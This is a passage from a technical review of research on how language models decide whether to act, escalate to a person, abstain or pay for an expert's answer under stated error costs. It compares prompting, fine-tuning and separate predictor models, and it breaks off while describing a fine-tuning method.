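A model's confidence was largely unrelated to how readily it escalated. Mixtral was overconfident but escalated readily, whereas GPT-5-mini was underconfident in most conditions but rarely escalated. A user therefore can't infer from a model's confidence whether it will act on a prediction or pass it to a person.

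### Stating the costs

The researchers then told two models that implementing a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so the models should implement an answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be correct. They scored each decision by whether it matched that threshold, and tested the models with this information both with and without extra reasoning.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
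|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen unless it could also reason at length. Reasoning without the stated costs made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so its decisions didn't improve. Stating the costs helped GPT-5-mini even at its lowest reasoning setting, which doesn't switch reasoning off completely.

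A model that wasn't given the costs can't be expected to use a threshold of 75%, so the scores of 62.0% and 64.7% in the rows without costs mostly show how far its default was from an arbitrary target. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition.

A larger gap in the evidence is that both models started with thresholds well below 75%, so they only had to become more cautious. Any mention of serious errors might have had that effect, whatever the value of R. A stronger test would use several values of R and include a model such as Llama 4 Maverick, which would have to become less cautious to reach 75%. Without such a test, the prompting results don't show that a model can turn a stated value of R into the right threshold.

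### Teaching the calculation

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples, gave much better results. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out a short calculation before each decision. The model takes the accuracy from the signal, subtracts it from 1 to get the error rate, multiplies that by R, and escalates if the result is above 1. With the loan signal's accuracy of 91%, the result is 0.36 when R = 4, so the model implements its prediction, and 1.80 when R = 20, so it escalates.

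The training examples covered three of the four tasks and six values of R from 2 to 50. The trained model chose the best action in every test case for 11 of 12 combinations of task and cost wording, and in 98.3% of cases for the twelfth. It also scored 100% on the film task, which it had not been trained on.

When the researchers removed the signal, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually putting it between 75% and 85%. At high values of R this didn't matter, because escalating was right for any accuracy in that range. At R = 4, where the threshold is 75%, the share of correct decisions fell to 48–68%.

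When a person asks about a chatbot's answer, the model usually has no signal of how often similar answers are right. The fine-tuning result suggests that a model can learn to apply costs reliably, but it doesn't show where a good estimate of p would come from.

### A second model that predicts errors

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, get that estimate from a separate model. They studied content moderation, where a language model decides whether a text or video falls into a category such as violence or hate. A much simpler model then estimates the probability that the decision is right. If the probability is above a threshold, the system accepts the decision. Otherwise, it sends the case to a human reviewer.

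The second model uses three kinds of information about the first model's output:

- **Token probabilities.** These include the probability of the chosen label, its lead over the next most likely label, and how widely the probability is spread.
- **Stated confidence.** The first model gives a number from 0 to 100 and a band from very low to very high.
- **Reasons for doubt.** Instead of yes or no, the first model can report that the evidence is inconclusive or that the policy doesn't clearly cover the case.

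A ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large weights, combines these features into a score. The researchers trained it on cases with known labels, converted the score into a probability, and chose the threshold on cases they had set aside. Leaving out the token probabilities caused the largest cost increase for most models, and leaving out stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%. Asking the first model to reason step by step inflated its confidence and worsened its calibration. This is consistent with the escalation experiments, where reasoning made Qwen escalate less when the prompt gave no costs.

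The estimates were often better than those from token probabilities alone. For GPT-4o mini on text, the chance of ranking a random correct decision above a random error rose from about 84% to 93%. The gains were less reliable on videos, where the second model ranked some models' decisions worse than a single token-probability measure did.

### Savings that depend on the accounting

With L for a missed error and c for a review, Bachar and colleagues calculate the cost as

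L × missed errors + (c − L) × caught errors + c × needless reviews.

They estimated the cost of a review, c, from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an undetected error, L, from the business lost when customers leave over such errors. By these estimates, a review costs about 64% as much as an undetected error.

The published formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. A missed error adds L to the total, and a caught one subtracts L as well as adding c. In the plain accounting used so far, a missed error adds L and every review adds c, with nothing subtracted. The double counting raises the value of p above which the system should trust a decision from 1 − c/L, or 0.36, to 1 − c/(2L), or 0.68.

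It also affects the savings. The published figures allow an estimate of the plain cost. The text test contains 150 errors, and trusting every decision costs $127, so an error costs about $0.85 and a review about $0.54. The number of reviews and the published total then give a rough count of the errors the reviewers caught. The last column below shows the plain cost for the second model.

| First model and test | Trust everything | Best single measure, published | Second model, published | Second model, plain |
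|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, text | $127 | $132 | $38 | $123 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, text | $127 | $74 | $41 | $128 |
| GPT-4o mini, video | $42 | $37 | $22 | $56 |
| Qwen3-32B, video | $42 | $47 | $47 | $58 |

The published total for GPT-4o mini on text is 71% lower than with the best single measure and 70% lower than with trusting everything. Under plain accounting, the saving over trusting everything almost disappears, and in the other three rows the system costs more than having no reviewers.

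The reason is that reviews are expensive here. If a review costs 64% as much as an error, reviewing reduces the total cost only when more than 64% of the escalated decisions are wrong. For GPT-4o mini on text, the second model escalated 148 decisions, and about 100 of them (68%) were wrong, just above that threshold. The best single measure escalated 331 decisions to catch about the same number of errors. The second model was therefore much better at finding errors, but finding them saved little at these costs.

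The same flags would be valuable where errors are more costly. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, trusting all of the roughly 900 text decisions would cost as much as 1,500 reviews, and reviewing them all would cost 900. Reviewing only the 148 flagged decisions would bring the total to about 650. Bachar and colleagues report costs for other ratios, but those numbers don't fit their formula. For GPT-4o mini on text, the reported cost falls from 78 to 38 and then rises to 178 as reviews become more expensive, but if the decisions stayed the same, it could only rise.

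### When the score has nothing to add

A separate escalation rule can't make up for a confidence score that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested this on support tickets that a system either routes to a department or leaves to a person. A correct route costs 0, leaving the ticket to a person costs 1, and a wrong route costs 5, so the break-even confidence is 0.80.

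In one test, GPT-4o mini reported a confidence of 1 for every ticket but was right only 45.9% of the time. Correcting its confidence with a separate set of tickets changed every 1 to 0.48. The corrected confidence was about right on average but still the same for every ticket, so the rule sent them all to a person. The same happened in seven of eight tests of language models. In the eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 routed 19 of 1,000 tickets, all correctly, which reduced the total cost by 1.9% compared with leaving everything to people.

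A simple word-based classifier did far better, cutting the average cost from 0.763, when every ticket was routed, to 0.472. The comparison with the language models isn't fair, because the classifier had learned from more than 33,000 labelled tickets, while the language models saw at most 24 examples and no definitions of the categories. But the result shows what the rule can achieve with an informative score. The classifier's best threshold was 0.60 rather than 0.80 because its scores understated its accuracy. Predictions with scores between 0.60 and 0.70 were right about 85% of the time.

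A service that advises people whether to rely on an AI model's answers could use a second model in the same way, if it had enough answers with known outcomes to train it. Moderation and ticket routing produce enough of this data because the same few categories come up thousands of times. A chatbot's users ask about subjects as different as tax and medicine. Bachar and colleagues' weaker results on videos are a reason to doubt that a predictor trained on one kind of question would work equally well on another.

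### From handing over a case to advising a person

In all of these studies, the system decides whether a case goes to a reviewer, and the reviewer doesn't have to be persuaded to look at it. A chatbot can only recommend a check, so the calculated savings would apply only if users always followed its advice. The savings would be smaller if users ignored good warnings, and could be larger if they recognised bad advice.

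The person's role also differs, because someone who receives an escalated case has to make the decision, whereas a user who checks an answer already has one to start from. This difference matters when people make mistakes, and the escalation, moderation and ticket studies all leave those mistakes out of their costs. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) adds the reviewer's error rate times the cost of an error to the cost of a review. If the reviewer is wrong with probability e, escalating is worthwhile only when p is below 1 − e − c/L. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states the general principle that a model should hand over a case when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking.

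Suppose that one error is as bad as 20 reviews. A perfect reviewer should then receive every case where the model's confidence, p, is below 0.95, but a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time should receive only those below 0.90. If a user's check misses 5% of errors and leaves right answers alone, the break-even confidence only falls from 0.95 to 0.947. The thresholds differ because the reviewer, unlike this user, can get a case wrong that the model had right. Using the reviewer's threshold of 0.90 to decide when to warn the user would therefore produce too few warnings.

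In the model of escalation in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), an expert's review reveals whether the language model was right, but accepting the answer does not. Similarly, a user who accepts answers on an assistant's advice may never learn which ones were wrong, and so may not notice that the assistant recommends too few checks.

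## Answer or abstain when errors are penalised

Most prompts in the escalation experiments stated how often similar predictions turned out right. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, from January 2026, ten models instead had to judge their own chances of being right. Each question came with a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a right answer, deducted λ points for a wrong one, and gave 0 for abstaining. The researchers varied λ from 0.1 to 100 and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

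If an answer is right with probability p, giving it has an expected score of p − (1 − p)λ. This is above zero when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.9 for a penalty of 9, and about 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

As with the Behavioral Alignment Score, the threshold equals the break-even confidence for a perfect check when the penalty is L/c − 1. A penalty of 9 therefore corresponds to an error ten times as bad as having to check.

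### Ten models that kept answering

The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions; GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models included small versions of GPT-5, two Gemini Flash models, Llama 4 Maverick, and reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Each model had to answer or abstain and state its confidence. The prompt gave the penalty but never the threshold.

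On HLE, the models were usually wrong, so they should have abstained on almost every question when the penalty was high. Instead, they answered nearly all of them, and their abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose.

The researchers measured this with policy consistency, the share of questions on which a model answers or abstains as the threshold rule prescribes for its stated confidence. Answering with a confidence of 0.8 is consistent with the rule at a penalty of 1 but not at a penalty of 9. The table gives results for five of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are divided by 1 + λ, which keeps them between −1 and 1, and abstaining on every question would score 0.

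| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score, model's own decisions | Score, rule applied to stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

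High policy consistency doesn't guarantee good decisions. Across all penalties, including small ones, consistency ranged from 58% to 82% on HLE, because a small penalty justifies answering at almost any confidence. A model can also be consistent by being overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency of the ten models at high penalties, but it scored worse than Gemini 3 Flash because it often stated enough confidence to justify answering when its answer was wrong.

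### Where the fault lies

The models' average stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. GPT-5-mini's average on HLE was 0.69 over all penalties and 0.67 over the high ones. Confidence should stay steady like this, since a larger penalty doesn't make an answer any less likely to be right. The steadiness also rules out that models kept answering because the penalty had distorted their confidence.

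When the researchers applied the threshold to the stated confidence themselves, all ten models scored better on HLE (last column of the table), so part of each model's loss came from how it used its confidence. The size of that part varied by model. For GPT-5-nano, it was nearly the whole loss. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, applying the threshold removed 0.31 of the loss and left 0.46, which came from confidence that was too high.

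Much of the improvement came from abstaining more often. Even with the rule, none of the ten models scored better on HLE than they would have by abstaining every time. On GPQA at high penalties, only three did, and the best of them scored 0.007. The models' stated confidence was good enough to show that most answers weren't worth the risk, but it could rarely be used to identify the answers worth giving.

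GPT-5-nano's results on GSM8K are an exception. Its average stated confidence was 0.81, but roughly 97% of its answers were right. At high penalties, its policy consistency was only 2%, yet answering as it usually did scored slightly higher (0.005) than applying the rule to its stated confidence (0.002).

The researchers also told models to decide based on their confidence, and to abstain if it was too low. Abstention rates and policy consistency barely changed.

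### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, first released in March 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option, corrected using other questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

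The earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. But its abstentions were not well targeted. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, which raised accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1% and cut the share of all questions it got right to 30.0%.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers calculated the average difference in Gemma 3 27B's internal activations between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed a question. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without this intervention, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. The researchers defined confidence here as the gap between the best answer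 and the abstention option, so the difference may have included some inclination to abstain as well as confidence in the answer, which makes the evidence a little weaker.

In the last experiment, the prompt told models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't follow it accurately. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, although the instruction was to abstain only below the threshold. Gemma hardly abstained at all until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and kept the most effective one. Its result shows that a model can follow a threshold, but it doesn't establish that a model will do so under an ordinary prompt. Kumaran and colleagues left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of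 questions when first given the option.

The two studies are compatible because a model can abstain more often when it is less confident without adjusting for the size of the penalty. Kumaran and colleagues compared questions that differed in the model's confidence, while the January study compared different penalties for the same kinds of question.

They also measured confidence differently. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence and the probability of the chosen option were only weakly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), and that each helped predict abstention. Low policy consistency could therefore partly reflect doubt, or a lack of doubt, that stated confidence doesn't capture. That wouldn't explain why abstention stayed flat while the penalty rose a thousandfold.

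### Being told a threshold or deriving it from costs

The prompts also differed in that Kumaran and colleagues gave models a threshold, while in the January study the models had to derive one from the penalty. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, a paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, suggests that models often miss this step. It tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on multiple-choice questions with various rewards and penalties. In one setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so there was nothing to gain by answering, yet three models refused only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions.

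When the questions were replaced with a pure gamble, in which one of four boxes contains a prize, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time under the same payoffs. Only four of 100 sampled replies to the science questions included an expected-value calculation, compared with 95 of 100 replies to the gamble. In one reply, a model stated a confidence of 0.95 but declined to answer because a wrong answer would lose 8 points and a right one would earn only 1. The expected score from answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, so the model should have answered.

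These models could do the arithmetic but rarely started it when they also had a hard question to answer. It helped to split the task into three separate calls, for the answer, the confidence and the decision, with each result passed to the next call. With a penalty of 8, this raised the average score of six models from −3.47 to −1.31 on GPQA and from −0.36 to 0.01 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt did little (−3.43 and −0.39). Refusing every question would have scored 0, a level that the separate calls barely reached on MMLU and stayed well below on GPQA.

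Stating a threshold doesn't solve the problem by itself, either. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained Qwen3-14B thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model answered 79% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong.

None of these studies tested one model on the same questions under both kinds of instruction, such as "a wrong answer loses 9 points" and "answer only if you are more than 90% sure". The escalation prompt described earlier gave the cost ratio and the 75% threshold together, so its results don't show the effect of each. Having to derive the threshold from the penalties probably adds error, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

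### Announcing a reward for abstaining

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve abstention with a prompt alone. They asked the model for a confidence score, told it the payoffs, and gave it five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Unlike the January study, *I-CALM* rewards abstaining. The main version gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know".

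Answering is then worthwhile when p is above (penalty + abstention reward)/(reward for a right answer + penalty), which is 1.4/2 = 0.70. After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, each part of the prompt affected GPT-5 mini's behaviour:

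| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% |
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| Without confidence | 25% | 26% |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% |

With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones, and 36% of the answers it gave were wrong. When the researchers instead ranked its answers by stated confidence and kept the same share, 32% were wrong. Zong and colleagues report that abstentions with the full prompt picked out errors 28.7% better than ranking on average, but the results varied by model, with gains of about 78% for Llama 3 8B and 16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini.

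The results at extreme payoffs show which numbers GPT-5 mini responded to. The break-even column uses the formula above, and the other results appear to come from the prompt without the principles.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Break-even confidence | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.994 | 47.4% | 90.6% |
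| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.014 | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% |

The model abstained somewhat more when an error lost 1 point than when it lost nothing. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 hardly changed its behaviour, although it should have made the model withhold almost every answer. The model responded much more to the reward for abstaining, but not enough. Even when abstaining earned 40 points, more than a right answer did, the model gave about two-thirds of the right answers it had.

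This matters for reliance advice because users are most likely to mention the harm an error would cause. Someone who asks whether to trust a tax figure will probably say how bad a mistake would be, but won't offer the chatbot a reward for recommending a check. If models respond to error penalties in the same way when they give advice, describing the harm more forcefully may not change the recommendation.

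### Training one model for many thresholds

Training with a fixed penalty teaches a model a single confidence threshold for answering. To suit different users, the model has to adapt when the prompt specifies another threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, put a target p in the prompt and rewarded the model with 1 for a right answer, −p/(1 − p) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A target of 0.9, for example, gives a penalty of 9. Under these rewards, the model maximises its expected reward by answering only when its probability of being right is above p.

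In an earlier attempt with these rewards, the trained model abstained equally often whatever the target was. He and colleagues reproduced this failure and traced it to the training algorithm, which samples several responses to each prompt. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation.

If half the responses in a group are wrong and half are abstentions, the rewards are −1 and 0 with a target of 0.5, and −9 and 0 with a target of 0.9. After the division, both groups have scores of −1 and +1, so the larger penalty has no effect. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so this happened throughout training.

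He and colleagues removed the division, which gives scores of −0.5 and +0.5 for the lower target and −4.5 and +4.5 for the higher one. Without the division, penalties at high targets could dominate training and make it unstable, so they multiplied all the rewards for a given target by (1 − p)^b and raised b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. At b = 1, a right answer scores 1 − p and a wrong one scores −p. The threshold remains p because the multiplier is the same for all three outcomes.

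They trained two Qwen3 models on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's average abstention rate increased from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. Models trained by three other methods hardly changed their behaviour. When they had to answer every question, the models trained with the new method were about as accurate as those given ordinary training.

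An average accuracy of 81% is still below a target of 90%, and the shortfall was larger on some question sets. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, the larger model's accuracy was below the target by 37 percentage points on average. It was 21 points below on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. On both sets, the model would have scored better by never answering. It had learned to respond to the target but still didn't recognise all the facts it didn't know.

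The alternative is to train a model to state its confidence and then apply the threshold outside the model. He and colleagues compared the two approaches using the b = 1 rewards, averaged over targets and benchmarks. The external threshold did better for the smaller model (0.173 against 0.153), but training the decision directly did better for the larger one (0.188 against 0.146).

Terven and colleagues had less success with similar training. They trained Qwen3-14B on thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. The trained versions were more cautious than the untrained model, but making the reward depend on the threshold had no reliable benefit over a fixed penalty. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points in the version trained on all three thresholds, and by 2.2 points in a control version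 whose reward ignored the threshold.

Terven and colleagues had also left out the division by the standard deviation, so that change alone isn't enough. Their rewards match those of He and colleagues at b = 1, and He and colleagues found that a model trained with b fixed at 1 couldn't tell targets apart. The different outcomes could be due to this or to the amount of training, since Terven and colleagues used only 504 questions in each run. Neither study tested which explanation is right.

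Terven and colleagues took fixed answers from the original Qwen model and trained a second copy of it to predict whether each answer was right. The system shows an answer only if this probability is above the threshold. This separate selector worked better than the original model's own judgement of the same answers, even after they corrected that judgement for overconfidence.

| Test and method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Average score |
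|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, original model's judgement | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA, trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open, original model's judgement | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open, trained selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

The selector gave more answers on TriviaQA, with fewer errors among them. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions that it had not trained on, it did worse than never answering. A partial human review found 40 right answers that the automatic marking had counted as wrong. Correcting these barely changed the gain on TriviaQA and did not establish a positive score on NQ-Open.

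### When the person already has the answer

The threshold for abstaining can differ from the threshold for recommending a check, even for the same question, because abstaining leaves the person without an answer to work from.

Suppose an answer is right with probability 0.6, and the losses are 10 for accepting a wrong answer, 1 for checking an answer, and 5 for finding the answer from scratch. If the model abstains, the person must start from scratch and loses 5. If the person accepts the answer, the expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the person checks it and starts from scratch only when it is wrong, the expected loss is 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3. The model should therefore give the answer and recommend checking it.

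A model that answers too readily may still give good advice, because it can recommend a check without withholding anything. A model that abstains at the right times may still overestimate how reliable an answer is once it is in the conversation. The abstention experiments can't show whether either happens, because the model produces the answer and decides whether to give it in the same reply.

Two of the methods come closer to advising people whether to rely on an answer. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* uses three separate model calls, the last of which gives the model an existing answer, the confidence in it and the payoffs, and has the model decide whether to use it. Terven and colleagues' selector also judges answers that are already fixed. Either method could recommend checking instead of abstaining if its threshold were based on the burden of checking rather than the loss from having no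 answer.

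## Paying for an expert's answer

In the abstention experiments, a model that doubted its answer could only withhold it. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let models accept a guaranteed loss of score in exchange for an expert's answer. This resembles checking, because the model accepts a certain loss to reduce the chance of an error.

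The main experiment used seven open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) with roughly 2 to 32 billion parameters, and 2,291 four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of the MMLU test. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, whether it came from the model or the expert. Consulting the expert deducted a fixed fee and a waiting cost from the score, even if the expert was wrong. Every question had 54 versions, one for each combination of expert accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), fee (0, 0.1 or 0.2) and waiting cost (six values from 0 to 1.5). The prompt stated all of these numbers.

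Let z be the model's probability of being right, a the expert's accuracy, f the fee and w the waiting cost. Answering has an expected score of z, and consulting has an expected score of a − f − w, so consulting is worthwhile when

z < a − f − w.

With a 95% accurate expert, a fee of 0.1, a waiting cost of 0.1 and an error cost of 1 point, the threshold is 0.75. This follows from the rule for an imperfect reviewer in the escalation experiments.

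To estimate z, the researchers asked each question separately without mentioning an expert, and measured confidence as Kumaran and colleagues did. The calibration error of the corrected values was between 0.018 and 0.059, so the rule gives a fairly reliable standard for judging the models' choices.

### Consulting at a guaranteed loss

At a waiting cost of 1.5 points, the right choice doesn't depend on z at all. With no fixed fee, the scores are:

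| Source of the answer | Score if wrong | Score if right |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0 | 1 |
| The expert | −1.5 | −0.5 |

With this penalty for waiting, even a right answer from the expert scores less than a wrong one from the model. Yet the seven models consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials, and six of them did so 3.7 to 15.1 percentage points more often than when there was no penalty.

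Models can reject a plainly worse option in other settings. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models choosing between investment portfolios uniformly respected stochastic dominance, meaning they favoured a portfolio whose payoffs were better across the board. The models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* also turned down a bad gamble when it came without a hard question.

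*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gives two reasons why models call on outside tools too often: they underestimate their own knowledge, and their training rewards only the final outcome. The first reason can't explain the guaranteed losses, because even a model that knows nothing would score higher by answering on its own. The losses would fit better with a habit of asking for help, learned in training that didn't penalize it, but nobody has tested this on these seven models.

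The rates depend heavily on the set-up. In the main experiment, the option to consult was always number 5, so a bias toward that label could have raised the rates. The researchers rotated the labels in a second test, which used 512 science questions from ARC-Challenge. At a waiting cost of 1.5 and an expert accuracy of 80%, Qwen3-4B still consulted on 58.3% of questions, but SmolLM3-3B did so on 6.9% and Gemma 4 E4B on 12.3%, compared with Gemma's pooled rate of 56.0% in the main experiment. The questions also differed, so the labels may not account for the whole drop. The seven models are not a random sample, because You and colleagues excluded models that consulted less than 5% or more than 95% of the time when help was free.

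### Weak responses to accuracy and cost

The models responded weakly, and sometimes in the wrong direction, to the numbers that should have determined their choice. The table shows the range across models in percentage points. The last row comes from a separate test on TriviaQA, where eight models could request an answer from a larger one.

| Change in the stated terms | Change in consulting under the rule | Observed change |
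|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost from 0 to 0.1 | −15.6 to −10.1 | −0.6 to +14.4 |
| Expert accuracy from 60% to 95%, no costs | +42.0 to +72.4 | −4.3 to +5.6 |
| Waiting cost from 0.1 to 1.5, TriviaQA | −100 to −15.8 | −6.6 to +2.4 |

Confidence was more clearly associated with consulting. When waiting was free, the models consulted on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions they were least confident about, and on 0.0% to 52.0% of those they were most confident about. Part of this could be an artefact of how the experiment recorded choices, since it counted a model as consulting if option 5 was more probable than each of the four answers. Suppose a model always gives option 5 a probability of 0.30 and divides the other 0.70 among the answers. If it strongly favours one answer, that answer might get 0.63, and the model is recorded as answering. If it is unsure, its best answer might get only 0.28, and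 the model is recorded as consulting. Confidence would then predict consulting even though the model never compared itself with the expert. The association also appeared on TriviaQA, where models wrote out their answers and stated their confidence separately, so it is probably not just an artefact.

By contrast, in the abstention experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B's decisions depended more on a directly stated threshold than on its confidence. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

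### Wording that changes the choice

Mentioning a wait could make models consult the expert more. When consulting did not lose them any points, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds increased consulting in five of the seven models, by 0.7 to 23.0 percentage points. This may be because any extra sentence about the expert draws attention to the option of consulting, which would also explain why introducing a small penalty so often increased consulting.

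Choices also varied between offers with the same expected score. Free help from an expert who is right 80% of the time has the same expected score as help from one who is right 95% of the time, with 0.15 deducted from the score for asking. On ARC-Challenge, raising the accuracy and the deduction together in this way made Qwen3-4B consult the expert 7.6 percentage points more often.

Some TriviaQA prompts described the delay as the state of a server, and each second of delay subtracted 0.01 points. As the delay grew to 20 seconds, Phi-4-mini consulted the expert less often, as it should have, going from 68.6% of the time to 29.7%. But at 150 seconds, when even a right answer from the expert would score −0.5, it consulted the expert 70.8% of the time.

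### The missing calculation

To find out where the choice between answering and consulting goes wrong, You et al. removed the questions and left only the numbers. A prompt might give the model's accuracy as 70%, the expert's as 90%, and the penalty for consulting as 0.3. The model should then answer by itself, because 0.7 is more than 0.9 − 0.3.

Each of the seven models identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, and six never misread the expert's accuracy. But all seven chose the better action in only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, where always answering or always consulting would have scored 50%. When the prompt gave both expected scores (0.7 and 0.6 in the example), they chose correctly in 83.4% to 99.7% of trials, so most of the difficulty was in working out those scores. The models had to reply with a label immediately, so they could not write out the subtraction.

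Supplying the expected scores alongside a real question was much less successful. In the original version of the test on ARC-Challenge, a table with the model's confidence and the expected score from consulting lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points. The average score changed by between −0.265 and +0.026 points per question. Unrelated text of the same length did much less damage, so prompt length wasn't the main problem. This is another reason to settle the answer first and supply the numbers in a separate call.

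### Forty-six models

A wider run covered 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The expert was 80% accurate, there was no fixed fee, and the six waiting costs were the same as before. At the highest cost, 28 models made the guaranteed-loss error of consulting the expert at a rate reliably above 5%, and 16 of them did so at a rate reliably above 50%. The error is common, but the other 18 models didn't clearly make it more than 5% of the time.

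These totals are weak evidence of how the error changes with a model's ability. The researchers read some models' choices from token probabilities, restricted others to a choice among five digits, and asked others for a structured text reply. A model that tends to choose option 5 in one format might not do so in another. Sample sizes also differed. A model tested on 100 questions had to consult on about 12% of them for its rate to be reliably above 5%, while one tested on 1,000 needed about 7%.

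The researchers tested the two GPT models on 100 questions at an expert accuracy of 80% and on a different set of 1,000 questions at 95%, so a difference between the two results could come from the questions as well as from the expert's accuracy. The paper gives these models' rates only as curves, and its totals don't identify which models consulted at a loss. The inclusion of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol is therefore not evidence that the strongest models share the error.

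Other studies suggest that stronger models have different problems. Chu and Huang found that GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly optimal choices about an unreliable partner, while six other models often bought tests that weren't worth their price. In Wu, Lee and colleagues' *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), GPT-5.5 could search the web before describing people, places and other entities. It searched in 32% of cases and scored 0.85, the same as without searching. Searching only where it helped would have raised the score to 0.94. No real policy could be sure of reaching that score, because it depends on hindsight, but GPT-5.5's searches were evidently not well targeted.

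Strong models can also ask for help too rarely. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed essential details from programming and database tasks and let agents question a simulated person. GPT-5.4 solved 86.0% of the database tasks with complete information but only 17.3% when it had to ask for the missing details, and its questions uncovered only 22.7% of those details. These agents had to notice that something was missing, whereas every prompt in the expert experiment offered help. A model might therefore accept too much help when a prompt offers it, but ask for too little when no prompt does.

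### Lower regret, less consistency

You and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Gemma 4 E4B and SmolLM3-3B to make better choices. Their own method, confidence-anchored payoff training (CAPT), works as follows:

1. Measure the original model's confidence z in each training question and keep that value fixed.
2. Calculate the expected score from consulting, A = a − f − w.
3. Convert the model's leaning towards consulting into a number q between 0 and 1.
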